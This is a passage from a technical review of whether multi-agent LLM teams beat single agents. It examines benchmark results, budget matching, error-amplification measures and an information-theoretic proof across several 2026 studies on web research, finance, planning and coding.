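CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) ).

S_main(t) is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number subagent i takes. Suppose three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, because the lead agent must wait for the slowest subagent. If the same 52 steps were split 17, 17 and 18, the stage would count as only 19. The lead agent therefore learns to divide work evenly under this limit, but the limit doesn't directly penalize the total number of tokens.

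None of the training tasks included an instruction to delegate. The team chose tasks that would be hard for one agent to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources. The model could therefore learn when delegation helps on tasks that favour it, but this training is less informative about how well it would decide whether to delegate on an ordinary question.

These results are percentages. WideSearch requires the agent to gather many facts from many sources. Its score reflects how many of the required items the agent finds and how many of the items it returns are correct.

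| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal swarm test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

*Kimi K2.5* emphasises Agent Swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp over the plain single agent. But a single agent that discarded its history when the context grew too long gained 14.3 points, only 3.5 fewer than the swarm. The team describes Agent Swarm as a form of context management, since each subagent works in a small context and returns only what matters. Context management seems to account for most of the swarm's benefit on BrowseComp.

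The case for the swarm is stronger on broad searches. On WideSearch, it needed a third of the time one agent took to reach low target scores, and less than a quarter for high ones. The internal test includes tasks that are easy to divide, such as reading more than 100 documents.

Running more subagents at once doesn't always make a system finish sooner. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as lead agents and measured how many subagents each ran at once, on average, and how much time it saved compared with running everything in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A lead agent can waste extra subagents by leaving some waiting for others or having them repeat the same work.

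## The 260-configuration experiment: one agent against four kinds of team

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They tested 260 configurations, each of them one model in one design on one benchmark. They tried to vary only the model and the way the agents work together, whereas companies that test their own agent teams often change the prompts, the tools or the token budget along with the number of agents.

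On web research, the best team did slightly better than the single agent, and the worst did much worse. The differences were far larger on financial analysis, where every team beat the single agent, and on planning, where every team did worse than it.

### The single agent and the four teams

The single agent runs the usual loop, and the teams differ in who can send messages to whom:

| Design | Messages | Model calls, at most | Average turns |
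|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | k | 7.2 |
| Independent team | Each agent sends its result to an aggregator | nk + 1 | 11.4 |
| Centralized team | A lead agent exchanges messages with each subagent | rnk + r | 27.7 |
| Decentralized team | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | dnk + 1 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid team | As in the centralized team, with some messages between subagents | rnk + r + p | 44.3 |

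In these approximate formulas, n is the number of agents doing the work, k is the number of steps each may take (per round, if there are rounds), r is the number of rounds the lead agent runs, d is the number of debate rounds, and p is the number of rounds of messages between subagents. The single agent could take 10 steps. The centralized team had three subagents that could each take up to three steps in each of five rounds, for a total of up to 45 steps plus 5 calls by the lead agent. The decentralized team had three agents and three rounds, and made about 28 calls.

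Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the percentage of extra turns a team takes:

O = 100% × (T_team − T_single) / T_single.

The centralized team averaged 27.7 turns against the single agent's 7.2, an increase of 285%. The increase was 58% for the independent team, 263% for the decentralized team and 515% for the hybrid. A curve fitted to these averages predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, but that is a long way to extrapolate from teams of three or four. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

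### Tasks, models and budgets

The benchmarks were BrowseComp-Plus (100 questions), Finance-Agent (50 questions for a financial analyst), PlanCraft (100 Minecraft crafting tasks), Workbench (100 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars), SWE-bench Verified (20 software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (20 command-line tasks).

The nine models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 before the tests on the last two benchmarks, so five architectures were tested with nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on two, for a total of 4 × 9 × 5 + 2 × 8 × 5 = 260 configurations. The published averages for the last two benchmarks also include Gemini 3 Flash, which is not part of this total.

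Every design had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues report that they also matched the maximum number of iterations and the number of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The settings allow the single agent 10 steps and the centralized team's subagents 45 in total. The single agent and the centralized team also had almost equal success rates, but the single agent had about three times as much success per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

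*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing comparisons of this kind, classes the matching as only approximate. Under its rule for reading such results, coordination didn't help if a team loses to an agent that used no more resources, but if a team beats an agent that used less, the extra resources might explain the win. The teams' losses in this experiment are therefore more informative than their gains.

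### Web research

On BrowseComp-Plus, the single agent answered 31.8% of the questions correctly and the decentralized team 34.7%, averaged over the nine models. The centralized team matched the single agent. The independent team answered about 21% correctly, which is 35% fewer than the single agent.

Each design made 900 attempts, 100 with each model, so the decentralized team got about 26 more answers right than the single agent. That is a small gain for a design that took 3.6 times as many turns on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents can explore the web in parallel but have trouble confirming each other's findings, so their messages carry little reliable information.

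The independent team's poor score isn't evidence against parallel attempts in general, because its aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. If the agents return different names, nothing in this design picks one, whereas Tongyi's Heavy Mode and majority voting are both meant to produce a single answer.

Kim and colleagues later ran the same benchmark with three newer models. The scores are in per cent:

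| Model | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

The best team gained 14 points with each Gemini model but only 3 with GPT-5.2. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the scores exaggerates these gains somewhat, but 14 points is still a large gain.

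The limit of ten steps probably held the single agents back. In the benchmark's original tests, the older GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question and scored above 55% even with keyword search. GPT-5.2 would normally do at least as well, so it probably scored only 45% here because it ran out of steps or had a weaker search tool. A centralized team avoids the limit by starting another round, and some of its gain may come from having more time to search.

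Another test mixed strong and weak models in one team. Centralized teams scored higher with the strong model as the subagents than as the lead agent. With Sonnet 4.5 as the subagents and Sonnet 3.7 as the lead, the team scored 42%, against 37% with the roles swapped. The gap was 2 points for a pair of GPT-5 models and 5 for a pair of Gemini models. These gaps are small for 100 questions, but all three are in the same direction, and it makes sense that a lead agent can't do much with poor findings. Anthropic's Research system had the opposite arrangement, with the stronger Opus 4 as the lead.

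### Why finance and planning came out so differently

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over models. Figures marked "about" come from rounded relative changes.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 | – |
| Finance-Agent | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
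| Workbench | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

On Finance-Agent, the centralized team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In one published trace, the single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, and spent five more turns searching without covering the topic broadly enough. In the team, one agent researched the regulatory news, another the filings, and a third the effects on the business. Each could start without the others' results, and the lead agent combined their findings.

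On PlanCraft, the score fell from 56.8% with one agent to 17.0% with the independent team. The single agent took three turns to make a diorite wall. It looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single call, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Kim and colleagues argue that messages between agents used up effort that should have gone into the task.

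Research questions can resemble either kind of task. Anthropic's question about the board members of many companies splits up as easily as the merger analysis. The invented question about a demolished bridge is more like PlanCraft, because each search depends on the result of the one before. BrowseComp-Plus has many questions with this kind of dependency, which may be why teams gained so little there. The finance result may overstate the value of a team, because the benchmark's questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes and the single agent had only ten steps.

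Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and report that teams stop helping above about 0.40. This score isn't much use for choosing a design. Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have nearly the same score but opposite results. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how badly teams did on the benchmark.

### The regression

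Kim and colleagues fitted a 20-parameter regression to turn these results into a general rule. It predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations held out of the fit, it explained 37.3% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373), or 41.3% when ability was measured on agent tasks. A version with only ability, tools and agents explained 36.0%, so the other 16 parameters added very little.

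Kim and colleagues report a penalty on tool-heavy tasks. Their regression multiplies the number of tools by each design's efficiency, which is its success rate divided by its relative number of turns. Efficiency is 0.466 for the single agent and 0.074 for the hybrid team. The coefficient on the product of tools and efficiency is −0.096, which they interpret to mean that coordination adds more overhead when there are more tools.

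The sign of the coefficient doesn't fit that interpretation well. The single agent is the most efficient design, so a negative coefficient lowers its predicted score the most on tasks with many tools. The raw scores don't show a clear penalty either. The decentralized team beat the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while the centralized team did much worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, which has only two. A separate coefficient for overhead and tools has the expected sign, but it is too small to distinguish from zero.

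The best-known result is the threshold near 45%. It comes from three terms of the regression:

score = … + 0.040a + 0.250b − 0.236ab + …

Here a is the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and b is the single agent's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Increasing a by one unit changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236b, which is positive when b is below 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold into a single-agent accuracy of about 45%. A team should therefore help when the single agent's accuracy is below about 45% and hurt when it is higher.

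A simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows why such a threshold could exist. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability u, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability v. If a fraction p of the agents are right, the expected change in accuracy is

(1 − p)u − pv,

which is negative when p is greater than u / (u + v). With u = 0.20 and v = 0.25, discussion starts to hurt at 44%. If the agents rarely give up a right answer, so that v = 0.05, it helps until accuracy reaches 80%. The threshold therefore depends on how well agents recognise a correct answer, and there is no reason for it to be the same on every task. The model also covers only agents that discuss the same question, not teams that divide the work.

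The regression picked the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations. Random choice would get 20% right, and a model based only on capability got 54%. But the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as those used to fit the regression. The regression also predicted that the hybrid team would do best for each of the three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, but the hybrid team did not do best for any of them.

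### How well does the threshold hold up?

The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than for some other parts of the regression. Results from one benchmark tend to resemble each other, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks are not 260 independent results. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the term −0.236ab rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The term 0.250b remained clearly significant, but it shows only that designs tend to score higher where the single agent does. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe this as support for the threshold. Another term that remained significant supports it better, because it suggests that designs with more error amplification do worse where the single agent is strong.

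The 45% figure is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Varying that coefficient alone across its interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.66 above it.

Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it predicted 15 correctly. The exception was GPT-5 on software bugs, where the single agent scored 65% and the best team 70%. The check counts teams as helpful if any of the four designs beats the single agent, which is easy with 20 tasks because one extra success adds 5 percentage points. At least one team won in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%. The centralized team won in only five of those cases, tied in two and lost in two. The independent team, the worst design overall,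 won in eight.

Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that random error can also create the appearance of a threshold. Suppose a single agent and a team would both solve 45% of tasks in the long run. If the single agent happens to solve only 35%, the team appears to help a weak agent, and if it happens to solve 55%, the team appears to hurt a strong one. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the agent's ability on different tasks from the ones used to measure the team's gain.

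Yang and Shi did this on Tau², a customer service benchmark, with six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Their centralized team lost in all ten cases where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, as the rule predicts. But the team also lost, by 13 and 22 points, in both cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%. Without a token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and was still 10 points behind in the other.

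A better-built team might have done better in this test, because the lead agent couldn't see the tool descriptions and the database agent made only about a quarter of the record changes exactly as ordered. A conversation with one customer is also harder to split among agents than a research question with many parts. Even so, the result suggests that a low single-agent score isn't enough reason to build a team.

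### Two measures of error amplification

The original version of the study reported that independent agents "amplify errors" by a factor of 17.2, and that centralized coordination limits this factor to 4.4. In a January 2026 post for Google, Kim and colleagues described the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and presented the centralized design as a safety feature.

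The figure can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. The single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks on average across the first four benchmarks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The 260-configuration version separates two measures. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks solved. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. From their average success rates, it comes to 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for the independent team and almost exactly 1 for the centralized team. The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work results from coordination failures, using the tokens in the record of each run. This is the measure that gives 17.2 for the independent team, 7.8 for the decentralized, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralized.

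The task-level measure is more relevant to a user who cares about wrong answers. The trace-level measure is also hard to interpret, because agents in an independent team never exchange messages, and the study's list of error types reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for that team. The list does support the narrower claim that a lead agent catches some mistakes. Centralized teams failed to use information their agents had already found in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline.

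### From 180 configurations to 260

The first version, from 2025, covered BrowseComp-Plus, Finance-Agent, PlanCraft and Workbench. Adding the two programming benchmarks weakened several of the main results:

| | 180 configurations | 260 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in held-out scores explained | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| Coefficient for the tool penalty | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Coefficient for the capability threshold | −0.408 | −0.236 |
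| Best design chosen correctly | 87% | 87% |

The first version also reported that the regression could predict scores on a benchmark left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.89. The later version drops this figure and says predicting scores on a new kind of task is difficult. It also calls the threshold a "practical selection rule" instead of a universal principle, which describes the evidence more fairly. The threshold stayed near 45% in both versions, even though its coefficient shrank by almost half.

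### Limits for deep research

The experiment is most informative about short tasks with a small budget. Ten steps may be more than enough for crafting a wall, but research agents such as MiroThinker can make hundreds of tool calls on one question. The experiment provides little evidence on whether subagents or context management works better in runs that long, when a single agent's context becomes crowded.

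The models also date from 2025. Single agents now score around 90% on the original BrowseComp, far above the threshold, so by the rule a team should no longer help. Yet Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K2.5 both did better there as teams than alone. These teams could use more tokens than the single agents, so the rule may still hold for a fixed token budget, but it is a poor guide for developers who can use a larger one.

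Kim and colleagues used the same untuned prompts for every model. This keeps the comparison fair, but it may hurt teams more than single agents, since a lead agent also has to write good briefs. Anthropic's lead agent did so only after the company improved its prompt.

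## Equal budgets: does one agent lose less information?

Kim and colleagues only approximately matched the budgets of their teams and their single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. They also argue mathematically that one agent should do at least as well, because messages between agents can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

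The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the single agent has everything the team has and uses it perfectly. Neither is guaranteed in deep research.

### The proof

Let Y be the correct answer, C the single agent's full context, and M the messages that a team makes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the number of bits by which C reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory,

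I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

In words, summarising or rewording a text can't create information about the answer that wasn't already in the text.

The theorem holds because M depends on Y only through C. Someone who already has C learns nothing more about Y from M, so I(Y;M|C) = 0. There are two ways to add up the information in C and M together, and they must give the same total:

I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M).

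The second term on the left is zero and the last term can't be negative, which gives the inequality.

Tran and Kiela then turn this into a claim about errors. Let P_e(C) be the lowest error rate that any reader of C could achieve, and P_e(M) the lowest for a reader of M. A reader of C could write the same messages the team would have written, ignore everything else, and answer from the messages in the best possible way. This reader's error rate is P_e(M). The best reader of C does at least as well, so

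P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

In an invented example, a bridge opened in either 1890 or 1891, and both years are equally likely. The context contains three pages, each of which independently gives the right year with probability 0.8.

| What the reader has | Information about the year | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three pages | 0.59 bits | 10.4% |
| A message with the year that most pages give | 0.52 bits | 10.4% |
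| A message with the year on the first page | 0.28 bits | 20.0% |

With all three pages, the best choice is the year that the majority give. This is wrong only if at least two pages are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. If a message includes only the first page's year, the error rate nearly doubles to 0.2.

The majority message also loses information, but it leads to the same answer. It omits whether the pages agreed. If all three agree, the majority's year is wrong 1.5% of the time, and if they split two to one, it is wrong 20% of the time. An agent could use this difference to decide whether to search again. The theorem therefore shows that a team can't beat an ideal single agent with the same context, but not that it must do worse.

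### When the agent misreads its context

The guarantee applies to an ideal reader, but a real model may overlook a page in the middle of a long context or confuse two similar dates. Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the effective context, what remains of C after such failures. Neither C̃ nor M contains more information than C, but the theorem doesn't determine which of the two contains more.

Suppose that in the bridge example the three pages are part of a long history, and the single agent misreads each year with probability 0.2. Each reading is then correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the majority is wrong 24.2% of the time. A subagent that reads only the first page, but reads it accurately in a short context, is wrong 20% of the time, so the team does better than the single agent even though it uses one page instead of three.

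Experiments with long searches suggest that this assumption often fails. When Xia and colleagues deleted old tool results from an agent's history, accuracy rose for both models described earlier, whereas an ideal reader could never benefit from a deletion. The same inequality applies to the report that IterResearch rewrites at every step, because the model produces it from the previous workspace. A single agent with context management therefore also gives up information for a context it can use better.

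### The test with matched thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used FRAMES and the part of MuSiQue, another question-answering benchmark, in which each question needs a chain of four facts. The models had no tools and had to answer from memory. The "single agent" was one model call that received the whole thinking budget. The teams divided the same budget among their members:

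- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, a worker does each step and passes on its result, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two models answer, then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several models answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

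A second version of the single agent had instructions to compare several interpretations of the question before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single | Single, several interpretations | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
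| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, most of the multi-agent teams outperformed the single agent, but that budget is too small for useful reasoning in any design. Tran and Kiela report that from 500 tokens up, a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

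The detailed results show some exceptions, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES at 500 tokens, the sequential and debate teams both scored 66.0% and the single agent scored 60.0%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. On MuSiQue, debate beat the plain single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up, although the single-agent version that compared interpretations closed most of the gap at some budgets. The intervals need some caution because a few don't contain their own scores. For example, debate scored 45.8% on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, but the interval given is 46.1% to 47.7%.

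With a budget of 10,000 tokens, three of the teams scored within a point of the single agent. But the budget was only an upper limit, and the teams used more of it. On FRAMES, Qwen scored 26.3% as a single agent, using an average of 1,307 thinking tokens. It scored 24.0% in a debate, using 4,061, and 26.3% in an ensemble, using 5,571. In this case, the single agent's advantage was that it used fewer thinking tokens.

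The wrong answers show how the sequential team lost information. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 MuSiQue questions, and only the team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's thoughts but not in its final answer. The single agent made this mistake in 9 of the 72. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted from the question.

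### Thinking budgets that don't hold

The two open models kept to their budgets, but Google treats Gemini's budget setting as a guide rather than a hard limit. When Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 tokens for each MuSiQue question, the single agent used 1,687 on average, according to Google's interface. The thinking text it returned was about 359 tokens long, and it had been almost as long with a budget of 1,000. Some of the reported reasoning may not appear in the text, so neither count reliably measures the computation.

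This fault probably explains much of the teams' lead at the smallest budget. On FRAMES, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 100 tokens, the sequential team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. But the team reportedly used 281 tokens, while the single agent used 84. Google sets a minimum budget for each model, so a team that makes several calls can easily exceed a small total. The open models stayed within budget, and with them the sequential team led by only about 1 to 3 points at 100 tokens.

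### Damaging the agent's thoughts

To test the prediction about imperfect reading, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B-A3B had to work from. These are scores on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens, in per cent, at the heaviest level of each kind of damage:

| Damage | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
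| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtook the single agent under heavy masking and replacement, as the theory allows, but only the replacement result is clear. The single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added, which is the condition closest to retrieving many useless web pages.

The experiment provides little evidence about long contexts, because its inputs were short questions and it damaged the model's own thoughts after the model wrote them and before it answered. The team's score may have hardly changed because its workers' thoughts were damaged but the messages they passed to each other were not. A closer test for deep research would put the same evidence in a history of 100,000 tokens and compare one agent reading it with several.

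### Subagents that read different pages

The proof also assumes that the team makes its messages from a context the single agent already has. This assumption fails when a lead agent's subagents run their own searches. If subagent 2 finds a page that the single agent never opened, its report can contain information that isn't in C, and the inequality doesn't apply. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax (2026)* describes a more general result with the same limit: a central decision-maker does at least as well as a network of agents if the agents receive no new outside signals, such as tool outputs.

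Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition precisely. Let X_shared be what all the agents can see and X_1, …, X_K what each one has found on its own. If

I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0,

then no amount of discussion can add information about the answer. If it is greater than zero, discussion might help. The condition covers all the private evidence together because separate pieces can be useless on their own. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Any two of the bits say nothing about the answer, but all three determine it.

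*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives a medical example with the same structure. A patient's chart suggests a heart attack, and three agents each obtain one further result. Together the results point to a tear in the aorta, but each agent has only one of them.

Having the evidence somewhere in the team isn't enough, because agents also have to report it and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1-8B choosing among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six criteria that favoured the right one. The results were:

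| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate among five models with partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among five models with partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |

Debate did better than voting but worse than guessing, which would get 25% right. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. The test used a small, older model, and stronger ones would presumably share more. However, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) also describes current agents as unreliable at combining what they have separately observed. Better reporting may not solve the whole problem, since *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can struggle to use even a complete message.

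The proof for one fully informed model also applies to a single research agent if it opens every page the subagents would have opened, because their reports would then contain nothing that isn't in its context. The agent needs a large enough budget to open all those pages, and it has to read a long context well enough to use them.

A highly condensed view of the evidence can be enough when the task has one short answer. *Argus* (2026) describes a system in which many searchers collect evidence and one "Navigator" model works from a condensed view of it. In the largest configuration, this view was 21,500 tokens long, about 1,200 times shorter than the searchers' combined output, and the system scored 86.2% on BrowseComp. Accuracy rose with the number of tokens the searchers used, so this isn't an equal-budget result.

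### BenchAgent: six teams on ten benchmarks

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with six published team designs, which the researchers rebuilt in one framework, BenchAgent. All of them used GPT-4.1. The main test covered 3,302 tasks in mathematics, coding, reading and other subjects, and the researchers ran it three times.

EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' prompts as it goes, was the only team to beat the single agent overall. It scored 79.7% to the single agent's 76.7% and used 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five teams trailed the single agent by 1.7 to 8.8 points. ChatEval used the most tokens, more than four times as many as the single agent, and scored 1.7 points lower, although it did much better than the rest at following detailed instructions.

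In a sample of 371 maths problems, ChatEval's discussion changed 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into correct ones. An ideal reader could have kept the correct answers, so the later agents made poor use of the information they received.

Results differed on GAIA, which requires web searches and reading files. With GPT-4.1, three of the six teams beat the single agent, two of them by only one and three tasks out of 165. The third, Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and assigns it to other models, solved 77 tasks to the single agent's 62 and used 28% fewer tokens. But with Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams. Fu and colleagues ran each GAIA test only once, so they can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

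BenchAgent's "single agent" can delegate web research to a search helper that takes up to ten steps of its own, so the comparison isn't quite one agent against a team. This setup is a lead agent with one subagent by the definition used for Anthropic's Research system. The framework also matches the number of steps in each execution, not total tokens, and a team may run several executions.

The choice of model and harness mattered more than the number of agents. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GLM-5 raised the single agent's score on GAIA from 37.6% to about 65%. A team of agents running GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, a different harness, scored 66.7% using about a ninth as many tokens as the single agent. That result is hard to interpret, because the tools and limits differed and the team did better on GAIA's hardest level than on its easiest.

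### PACE: what earlier comparisons left out

A team of five agents that beats one model's first answer may do so only because it had five tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE audit re-examined nine published studies for this effect. Five of them allowed the same team to be compared with both a single attempt and a vote over several independent attempts. The teams beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat the vote.

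Across 474 comparisons in which the single model could also sample several answers or had a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the single model in 74% of cases. These figures don't estimate how teams perform in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits and much of the sample consists of debate designs. In the one study that compared systems over a range of costs, teams scored 2 points higher.

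The audit also makes Tran and Kiela's result look less decisive. Averaged over all budgets, their sequential and debate teams trailed the single agent by 0.7 points, and without the sequential team the difference was 0.2 points in the teams' favour. These averages include the 100-token budget. From 500 tokens up, debate averaged 1.4 points behind the single agent and the sequential team 3.3. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that the sequential design is one long chain of thought divided into several calls. If so, the strongest evidence for the single agent comes from the design least like a team.

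A new experiment in the same work compared debate with voting on difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B scored 56.7% after three rounds of debate, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is too small to be meaningful. But all five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five models that answered independently. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats agreement among agents as a sign of reliability.

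### Parallel subagents in coding

Coding provides better evidence about today's products because researchers can turn subagents on or off and measure what each run costs. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent build whole programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. At $3 per task on one benchmark, the single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67.6% of the tests on average, while the agent with subagents had not yet produced a working program.

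These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. A single task accounted for 2.5 points of the newest model's 4.7-point gain.

The gain was larger on hard tasks, partly because the single agent stopped checking its work too soon. In one benchmark, agents could run the original program and compare its output with their own. Lyu and colleagues added one instruction to the single agent's prompt: explore the original program thoroughly before starting, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. The table shows the gains over an ordinary single agent on 16 hard tasks, in percentage points:

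| Model | With subagents | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.8 | −1.5 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, one instruction produced about three-quarters of the average gain from subagents. It raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. The newest model already worked for longer by itself, so both the instruction and the subagents helped it less.

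Part of the benefit also came from fresh context, since each subagent starts with an empty conversation. Lyu and colleagues took three programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and had agents continue the work in two ways. One agent resumed the old conversation, while the other started a new one with the existing code and cleared its context every three hours. The fresh agent made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons but finished clearly ahead in only one.

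In that case, the resumed agent spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later, it had still not passed any more tests. The fresh agents tested a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A new team starting from the same code progressed faster than one fresh agent but scored no higher for the same money.

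Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a similar test on 50 web applications, with each set-up run once:

| Model and reasoning effort | Single score | Team score | Single cost per app | Team cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
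| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

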